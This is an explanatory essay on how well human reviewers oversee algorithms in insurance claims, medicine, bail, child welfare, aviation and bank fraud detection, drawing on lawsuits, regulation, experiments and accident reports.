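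In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed some claims but let one continue under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids racial discrimination in housing. That claim rests on disparate impact, the principle that a policy can be unlawful if it harms one racial group more than others without good reason, even if nobody intended it. Kendall found that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). The ruling is not a finding of discrimination, because at that stage a judge assumes the facts the plaintiffs allege are true.

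The survey can support a claim that Black customers had a harder time, but it can't show why. The software might have flagged them more often, or adjusters might have treated them differently after an identical flag. Their claims might also have differed in ways the survey missed. To separate these explanations, the plaintiffs need State Farm's records of which claims each tool flagged and how each flagged claim was then handled.

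They have struggled to get that far. The court docket in Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* includes a February 2024 order in which a magistrate judge observed that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged screening tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure." He limited the first stage of evidence gathering to tools that separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from straightforward ones, and told the parties to begin by identifying those tools. He also rejected State Farm's proposal to cover only machine learning and AI, because that could leave out simpler algorithms.

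The plaintiffs also sent subpoenas to seven outside companies, including Salesforce and the insurance data firm Verisk Analytics. Another magistrate judge put these on hold in April 2024 while he considered State Farm's objections. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused the plaintiffs' request to compel more evidence. According to Clearinghouse, the two sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026. No court has yet ruled on whether State Farm discriminated.

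### AI agents on small claims

Allianz divides the work another way in Project Nemo, which it launched in Australia in July 2025. Nemo handles claims of up to A$500 for food that spoils in a power cut. These claims are simple, but thousands can arrive after a storm, when adjusters are busy with damaged houses.

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a chain of seven AI agents, programs that each do part of the task. A planner starts the process, and a cyber agent looks after data security. Others check that the policy covers spoiled food, confirm that bad weather matching the claim occurred, and look for signs of fraud. A payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then sends a summary of the others' decisions to an employee, who makes the payment decision. The claim reaches the employee in less than five minutes.

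Allianz reports that Nemo cut processing and settlement time by 80 percent, and that claims under A$500 now take less than a day instead of about seven. It has not published how often Nemo is wrong or employees disagree with it. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much the human step contributes. An employee who reads only the audit agent's summary would probably miss a mistake that the summary repeats, such as a weather record for the wrong suburb. An insurer also has little reason to pay for a longer review of a A$250 claim.

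Allianz's descriptions of human oversight differ between its products. In the account of Nemo, a manager says that "payout decisions are never automated" and that a human in the loop is a core principle of all the company's AI applications. Yet software settles about half of German pet claims on its own. Elsewhere, Allianz defines human-in-the-loop oversight as people monitoring the AI and being able to intervene, which is closer to human-on-the-loop oversight.

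As with health claims, human review is most valuable when the software would refuse to pay. Allianz sends potential rejections to experienced claims handlers and trains employees to challenge the AI's recommendations. It could probably let Nemo pay the clear cases automatically and have people check a random sample of them, so that staff have more time for the rejections.

### What insurance regulators ask for

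In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state's regulator can issue as its own guidance. The law firm Day Pitney explains that insurers using AI must still obey existing law, including the rules on unfair claims settlement, even if a vendor supplies the AI. Connecticut issued its version in February 2024. The Connecticut bulletin provides guidelines for governing AI and describes the documents regulators may request in an investigation, according to the Connecticut Insurance Department (2024).

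The NAIC has since drafted a common set of questions, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* notes that it is not a new law, a certification or a rating system. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026, but the NAIC cannot require states to take part. According to NAIC minutes, a representative of property insurers told regulators that the industry saw no need for a model law.

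The August 2026 draft in the NAIC (2026) meeting papers asks insurers how many AI systems they use in each part of the business, including claims and fraud detection. For systems that directly affect consumers, it asks whether a human is in the loop, whether the volume is high, how the company finds and fixes errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The questions about volume and staffing are especially useful because together the answers give a regulator some idea of how long an employee can spend on each claim.

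The draft may not fully capture the harm of a fraud flag. It defines direct consumer impact by a system's potential to create "final consumer outcomes," such as denials and settlements, so an insurer could argue that software that only refers claims to an investigator has no direct impact. Regulators could close this gap by asking how long flagged customers wait and how many are cleared by investigators.

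In August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators that the most consistent answer he gets to questions about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. He said he hears this mostly in conversation and sees little documentation. He suggested that an insurer should be able to give an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. That would expose a company where nobody ever intervenes, but a large insurer could find one example among thousands of routine approvals. It would be more informative to know how often reviewers change results for each type of claim.

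Regulators will keep insurers' answers confidential as far as each state's law provides, so the supplement may do little to help claimants like Huskey find out what software handled their claims. The NAIC's working group aimed to adopt a final version at its fall 2026 meeting. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* that Connecticut has since proposed going further, with ongoing tests of AI in claims and a requirement that insurers be able to halt unauthorized AI actions.

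## Why reviewers defer to the machine or overrule it wrongly

A reviewer can accept a machine's output when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. Automation bias leads to the first mistake, and the second often comes from distrust of algorithms, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Counting overrides is not enough to tell which mistake a reviewer is making. If software is right about 95 claims in 100, a reviewer who overrides the five wrong decisions gets every claim right, but one who overrides five correct decisions lowers accuracy to 90 percent.

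### Flight simulation and the origin of the idea

A group led by the psychologist Linda Skitka, working with NASA, did much of the early research on automation bias. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced when a gauge or the map called for a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

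Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Skitka calls missing an event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error.

The aid still improved students' overall performance. On the remaining 88 events, students who had it responded correctly to 83, compared with 72 for those without it, and over all 100 events they scored about 89, compared with 84. But the aid made them worse at the events where it failed, which are the ones a human monitor is there to catch.

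These were students earning course credit, but pilots have made similar mistakes. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in one simulator study shut down an engine in response to a false fire message.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments with professionals involve doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

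| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent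 for the group with unaltered recommendations. About 70 percent of the participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Other experiments report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample was above 25 percent. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, and correct advice led them to fix a mistake in 29. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), harm from adopting a wrong AI output occurred in 0.2 percent of observations.

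These percentages are hard to compare, because some researchers count only the cases in which the machine was wrong and others count every case. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, give enough detail to calculate the percentage both ways. They had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer, with cited sources, from an AI system called CORA. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of those 48 decisions, which is 35 percent of them but only 2 percent of all decisions. The 35 percent measures how well physicians resist bad advice, while the 2 percent also depends heavily on how often the machine gives it.

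### Doctors who reject good advice

The same physicians rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. In 171 decisions, their initial answer was wrong and CORA's was right, but they did not adopt CORA's answer in 61 of them. Seeing CORA's answers raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But the published counts imply that CORA was right 87.5 percent of the time, so the physicians would have done better on these questions by always following it.

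Research on distrust of algorithms is usually traced to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In their experiments, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes stopped relying on it, even when it still forecast better than the human alternative. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, note how widely businesses accepted the idea that people distrust algorithms. The clothing company Stitch Fix, for example, chooses items partly by algorithm but includes a personal note from a stylist in each shipment. Yet in Logg, Minson and Moore's own experiments, laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person.

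Both reactions occur, and the task may determine which is stronger. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) observe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where a person could in principle know the right answer, and aversion mostly in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best model is often visibly wrong.

Some experts barely react to the machine. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but a more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. This protected applicants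 from an arbitrary choice of model, though it would also have limited the benefit of a correct score.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Legislators tend to assume that a person in charge will catch the machine's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found this assumption throughout. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others require that officials be free to depart from the machine's advice, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight.

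Green argues first that people can't do what these policies ask. A formal approval can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions, as with the insurance laws. Officials with real discretion often override good advice and follow bad advice. "Meaningful" oversight usually requires officials to understand the algorithm and weigh its output against other factors. But explanations have not made people better at spotting an algorithm's errors, and automation bias persists even after training.

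His second argument depends on the first. If oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame from the agency that chose the system to the employee who used it. His main example is a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion, because it was worried about errors and bias in the scores. Green replies that the scores are useful only if they influence sentences, in which case their errors and bias influence sentences too. If an agency expects its staff to override a tool often, it should improve the tool or stop using it.

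Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He does not want to leave the decisions to machines. His requirements seem sensible even if his view of human ability is too pessimistic.

### A child-welfare hotline with faulty scores

The best evidence against Green's first argument comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and Green acknowledges it. Hotline workers there decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with public services. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's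 approval to decide against investigating.

The county later found that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong data, often by returning zeros from the database. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores the workers had seen.

The workers had often noticed that something was wrong. Among reports shown with scores from 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30 percent of the rest. The findings supported the workers' decisions, as investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

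Workers were less good at correcting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66 percent of all reports labeled mandatory and 57 percent of those given the label by mistake. So they overrode the mistaken labels more often, despite needing approval, but still investigated most of these families. The label may have influenced them, since they investigated only about 45 percent of reports overall, although the mislabeled cases were probably riskier than average.

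These workers had unusual advantages. They heard the call, could look up the correct records in the county's database, and had done the job before the tool existed. The errors in the study also came from a broken calculation, and may have been easier to notice than a working model's mistake about a family. The study disproves the claim that people can never oversee an algorithm, but it gives little reason to expect reviewers who see only the score to do as well.

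### Bail judges who do worse than the algorithm

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city also had information that their algorithm lacked, and most of them used it badly. These judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The algorithm predicts whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges, who overrode 18 percent of the recommendations.

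These overrides are hard to judge because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers got around this by using the court's nearly random assignment of cases, which gave lenient and strict judges similar defendants. The behavior of defendants released by lenient judges therefore helped to show how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges did not look worse simply for releasing more people.

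On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The successful judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not consider. The others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release.

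Accuracy is a fair test in this city because the law requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges elsewhere may have other legitimate aims, so the result may not apply there. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that there is still little evidence on when judges' overrides help. They also find that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

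### When a person and a machine do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks that were scored differently. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better.

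Most of these tasks were decisions in which a person made the final choice. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the pattern. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time in each of two tasks. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine.

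Later experiments with doctors support the same conclusion. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial that included 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those without, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using it did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

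As machines improve, a human decision-maker will lower average accuracy on more tasks. But most of these experiments gave the person and the machine much the same information. A written medical case, for example, leaves out what a doctor learns by examining the patient, so the results are weaker evidence about reviewers who can gather new information.

### Causes of both errors

Reviewers check less thoroughly when their workload is heavy. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave in to wrong advice no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

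Reviewers also stop trying when their work seems pointless. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their corrections mattered. A better interface made the work more interesting but did not remove that doubt. The doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Reviewers may similarly pay less attention when the machine is very good. In an experiment described in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance.

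Fear of blame affects decisions even when a reviewer has time. An official whose decision turns out badly can blame the recommendation if they followed it, but not if they overrode it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this mathematically by treating the recommendation as a default that officials are penalized for rejecting. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent, apparently because judges would be blamed less for a mistaken release. This protection can improve decisions if judges would otherwise detain people just to be safe, but judges get the same protection when the recommendation is wrong.

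Employers can add to this pressure by penalizing disagreement, as UnitedHealth's managers reportedly did with their 1 percent target for rehabilitation stays. The hotline's approval rule was a milder deterrent, and workers still declined to investigate a third of the reports labeled mandatory, so a modest obstacle does not always stop people from overriding. A target that affects someone's pay or job could well have a stronger effect.

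Missing information can cause either error. A reviewer who sees only the data the machine used has little reason to reach a different decision, as in Michigan's unemployment cases. A reviewer who does not know what the machine has already taken into account may count the same fact twice and overrule a sound decision.

Explanations meant to fill this gap often change only how much people trust the machine. They did not help the fraud analysts described earlier, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect across their experiments. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice did not solve the problem.

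Chanda and colleagues found that citations can make physicians more likely to accept CORA's answers, whether right or wrong. When physicians thought a source supported CORA's answer, they adopted 77 percent of the right answers they had missed, compared with 34 percent when they saw no support. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if they saw no support. These last numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed to have support may have been more plausible to begin with. Still, a reviewer who checks the sources can end up more confident in a mistake.

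### Countermeasures and what they cost

Some obvious remedies failed in early tests. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found no significant difference from adding another crew member, displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction, or telling students they must check the aid. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

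Asking reviewers to **record their own judgment first** should make it harder for the machine to shape it.

Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's may not stop them from wrongly deferring to it. The physicians in Chanda's experiment and the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* all judged first, and many still gave up right answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped doctors whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may matter less than expected. Judging first also takes time, because the reviewer has to work through each case without help. An insurer or bank could limit the extra work by asking for an independent judgment only on proposed denials or on a random sample. The recorded judgments also show later which decisions reviewers changed after seeing the machine's answer.

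There is better evidence for **showing uncertainty**. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, both based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9. The trial cannot show which part of the display helped. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from displaying the AI's confidence, so the ratings from other models may be what helped. Those ratings require running several models on every case, and a green light on a wrong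 answer could make a reviewer less careful than no light would.

An organization can also **plant known errors** among the real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. The trials with deliberate errors show that this works as a measurement, but it is less certain that it makes reviewers more alert. In Skitka's first experiment, students made fewer errors if they thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often, but that is only a correlation. Planted errors could also lead reviewers to overrule correct decisions, since people who see an algorithm fail tend to reject its good advice too. Reviewing the planted cases would take fairly little time. If one alert in 50 were planted, an analyst who reviews 60 a day would spend about ten minutes a day on them, and the bank with 97 analysts would need about two more. The bank would also have to make sure that no planted decision reached a customer.

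Most other remedies require **enough time for each case**, which means hiring more staff. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the hotline workers succeeded partly because they had time to look through the county's records. Extra time helps little if reviewers have no further information to examine. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which physicians using GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, so an employer who introduces AI mainly to speed up reviews may lose some of the benefit.

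The most promising change is to give reviewers information the machine lacks. Access to such information helps explain why hotline workers could correct faulty scores and why a few judges beat their algorithm. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which AI predictions improved accuracy only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. Someone has to collect this information, for example by calling a customer or requesting a medical record, and doing so can intrude on privacy.

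It can also make decisions worse, as it did for most of the judges. An organization therefore needs to teach reviewers which facts predict the outcome and check who uses them well. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled decision-makers and, where that fails, limiting the discretion of the least skilled. A bank could limit discretion by letting analysts with a good record override the software on their own and requiring a second opinion from the rest. This would be harder in a court, where every judge has the same legal authority.

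## Situations the machine was not designed for

Engineers design and test a machine for a certain range of conditions. Reviewers learn when to trust the machine mostly from cases within that range, so even those with a good record of overrides may struggle with cases outside it.

Software sometimes detects that its inputs make no sense and reports the problem, as the computers of Air France 447 did when they disconnected the autopilot. In other cases it acts on bad information, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. In either case, a failure can cause harm before anyone has time to respond. On a Qantas flight in 2008, the flight control computers acted on false readings, and within two seconds people were hitting the ceiling.

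### Qantas 72

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 with 315 people aboard was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. One of the three units that supply the flight control computers with data began sending intermittent false values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the captain flew by hand. Two minutes after the spikes began, the nose suddenly dropped. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

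The computers compared the three units' angle-of-attack values 25 times a second. If one value stayed too far from the middle one for more than a second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. To handle briefer errors, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds whenever either of the two main sensors disagreed with the others, then took a new reading.

The flaw was that the software accepted the new reading without comparing the three sensors or applying the usual limit on how fast the value could change. A single short spike was harmless because it ended during the hold, but if a second spike was present when the hold ran out, the software treated it as real.

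In Airbus's reconstruction, the true angle was about 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6. The software averaged sensors 1 and 2:

(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees

The computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall. Stall protection moved the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, by 4 degrees. A separate function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added another 6 degrees.

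Using the middle of the three values would have given 2.3 degrees and prevented the dive. The computers did this for most other data, but Airbus had a good reason to treat the angle of attack differently. Sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the aircraft, so a sideways slip can make both read incorrectly and make the correct sensor look faulty. Airbus's method guarded against this known problem but had a flaw that its designers had not foreseen.

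The captain pulled back on his sidestick as soon as the nose dropped. According to the ATSB, his input could not affect the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. In a second, gentler dive less than three minutes later, the delay was about 2.8 seconds. The aircraft then responded normally, but it had lost 690 feet in the first dive and 400 in the second. The hard limit that stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft also stopped the captain from correcting the computer. A pilot who could have overridden the protection might have ended the first dive sooner, but probably not soon enough to prevent most of the injuries.

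The backups did not help much either. The teams that wrote the software for each computer's command and monitoring channels had worked from the same specification. The channels sampled the data at slightly different times, so their outputs differed during the first dive, and the system moved control of the elevators to another computer. That computer processed the angle of attack the same way and commanded the second dive.

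This was the only such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, a rate of about 3.6 in 100 million hours. The certification rules allowed up to 10 in 100 million hours for a "hazardous" failure, defined as one that might seriously injure or kill a small proportion of those on board. The design therefore met the standard, although the flaw had not been found in peer reviews, a safety assessment or simulations. The designers had also limited the damage that stall protection could do near the ground. Below 500 feet it activated only if the reading stayed high for two seconds, and the computers would have rejected a unit that produced a spike that long.

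### JetBlue 1230

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the autopilot corrected the dive after four to five seconds. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the US safety board's records, gives the altitude loss as about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

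A pilot had to recover the Qantas aircraft, but on the JetBlue flight the autopilot stayed on and recovered the aircraft itself, at about the point when a pilot in the FAA's cruise tests would only be starting to act. It probably could because it runs on separate computers from the flight controls and still had good data about the aircraft's path. People were still hurt, so even automatic correction can be too slow to prevent injuries.

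About four weeks later, people on the ground also intervened. On November 28, Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. European and US regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the aircraft carried passengers again. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft worldwide, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article by SIDC, a Belgian center that monitors space weather.

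ch-aviation reported that the fix for newer aircraft was mostly to reverse a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, while some older aircraft needed new hardware. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US aircraft under the order might need the change, at three hours' work each. Regulators could act this quickly because Airbus knew which aircraft had the affected version and had an earlier version available. A bank can likewise go back to the previous version of its fraud model if it has kept it.

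Investigators have not established what caused the dive. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, identifies one of the two elevator and aileron computers as the source. The BEA's preliminary note says the dive probably happened while control was switching between those computers. Neither document explains why the computer failed.

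The evidence for radiation is indirect. According to SIDC, Airbus tested several scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a particle strike that changed data in the computer's memory. SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible than solar radiation, because no burst of solar particles was under way that day. A particle strike could be consistent with the BEA's note if corrupted data led to the switch.

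In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor." Three passengers allege in a lawsuit, reported in AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault when control switched between the computers.

The ATSB never found out what triggered the Qantas data spikes either. It considered a particle strike but found too little evidence to decide. Airbus could still fix the software, because a computer that tolerates false data is safer whatever the cause.

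### When customers' habits change

Fraud models can face cases they were not designed for even when the equipment works properly, because the payments they assess change after the bank installs them. Researchers call this concept drift or dataset shift. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes three sources: fraudsters change their methods when their attempts fail, honest customers change their habits, and companies update other models that act earlier in the process. For example, if a shop improves the model that screens logins, different kinds of fraudster will reach the model that screens payments.

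The COVID-19 pandemic suddenly changed honest customers' habits. Many fraud tools look for spending that doesn't fit a customer's usual pattern. Visa warned in a paper on the pandemic that almost all spending had become unusual, so the share of false positives would inevitably rise sharply. According to PYMNTS's *How FIs Adapt Fraud Detection During Times Of Behavioral Upheaval*, financial institutions generally compared purchases with those of the previous 90 days, a period that no longer showed what was normal.

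A 90-day purchase history is slow to reflect a change in habits. Suppose a customer who made 10 percent of her purchases online starts making 70 percent of them online. After 30 days, her online share over the 90-day period is only (60 × 10 + 30 × 70) / 90 = 30 percent, so her new routine still looks suspicious.

The bank in the previous sections, which handles a million payments a day, shows how this could affect reviewers. Its model normally catches 800 frauds a day and flags 0.5 percent of honest payments, which produces 5,795 alerts, enough work for 97 analysts. If it caught the same number of frauds but began flagging 2 percent of honest payments, it would produce 20,780 alerts a day. The bank would need about 347 analysts, and the share of alerts that were fraud would fall from 14 to 4 percent.

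The pandemic's measured effects were less uniform than this example suggests. Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits* reports that the Bank of England surveyed 32 UK banks in August 2020. About 35 percent of them, or roughly 11 banks, said their machine learning models were performing worse, according to Finextra. The survey covered models of all kinds and does not show how much worse the fraud models became.

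Replacing a model can take much longer than recognizing that conditions have changed. American Express normally needed about three months to build and introduce a new fraud model. During the pandemic it needed nearly a year, and the new model did not reach all 112 million of its cards until January 2021, according to Tech Brew (2021).

### New scams and unusual claims

A model trained on past fraud has few or no examples of a new scam until victims report it. Many older signs of fraud, such as an unfamiliar device or a distant location, show that someone other than the customer is using the account. These signs are absent when a scammer persuades the customer to pay, as in most of the Singapore cases, because the customer is at home, on their own phone, and knows the password.

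Claims software can have a similar gap in its data. Suppose an insurer trains a model on a million past claims, 50 of them from patients with a rare disease. If the model wrongly denied all 50, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.005 percentage points. The insurer would have to test that group separately to notice the errors, and 50 cases might be too few to show whether a revised model was any better.

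Simple rules can have the same problem without any training data. Cigna's list apparently made no allowance for tests that doctors need to make a diagnosis, such as van Terheyden's. Michigan's MiDAS averaged earnings over a quarter, which makes sense for someone who worked throughout it, but people who claim unemployment benefits have often just lost a job partway through the quarter.

### Why confident errors escape detection

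Comparing sensors reveals an error only when they disagree. If two of the A330's three angle-of-attack sensors had failed in the same way at the same time, the computers would have rejected the correct one. Airbus knew this when it designed the aircraft but considered such a failure extremely improbable.

A bank can also treat a low confidence score as a warning and send the case to an analyst, but many models report higher confidence as a case gets further from anything in their training data. Suppose a simple fraud model divides each payment by the customer's usual amount to get a ratio, r. It then calculates z = 2r − 6 and converts z into a probability of fraud with the standard formula 1 / (1 + e^−z).

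| Payment compared with usual amount | z | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| The same | −4 | 1.8% |
| Twice as large | −2 | 11.9% |
| Five times as large | 4 | 98.2% |

If the training data contained no payments more than twice the usual size, it provides no evidence about a payment five times as large, and the model scores that payment by extending the pattern it found among smaller ones. An honest customer stocking up before a lockdown would get a fraud score of 98 percent, and a bank that sends only uncertain scores to analysts would block the payment automatically.

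Models built from decision trees, like the American Express model with its more than 1,000 trees, fail differently. A tree sorts payments by a series of thresholds. If the highest threshold for the amount is $1,000, the tree treats payments of $2,000 and $50,000 alike, even if its training data included few or no payments as large as $50,000.

*Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) notes that most work on card fraud detects a change only after errors increase. A bank can get an earlier warning by testing whether the payments themselves have changed. The paper proposes such a test and tries it on Belgian card payments from March to May 2015.

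*Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) describes a classifier trained to tell one day's payments from another's. The further its accuracy rises above chance, the more the two days differ. Weekdays resembled one another, Sundays resembled public holidays, and Fridays resembled Saturdays. A bank using this test should therefore compare a Sunday with earlier Sundays, or it will get a false alarm every week.

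This test would probably detect a lockdown but could easily miss a new scam. If the scam accounted for 200 of a million daily payments, or 0.02 percent, the overall mix of payments would hardly change, and each fraudulent payment might look like an ordinary transfer.

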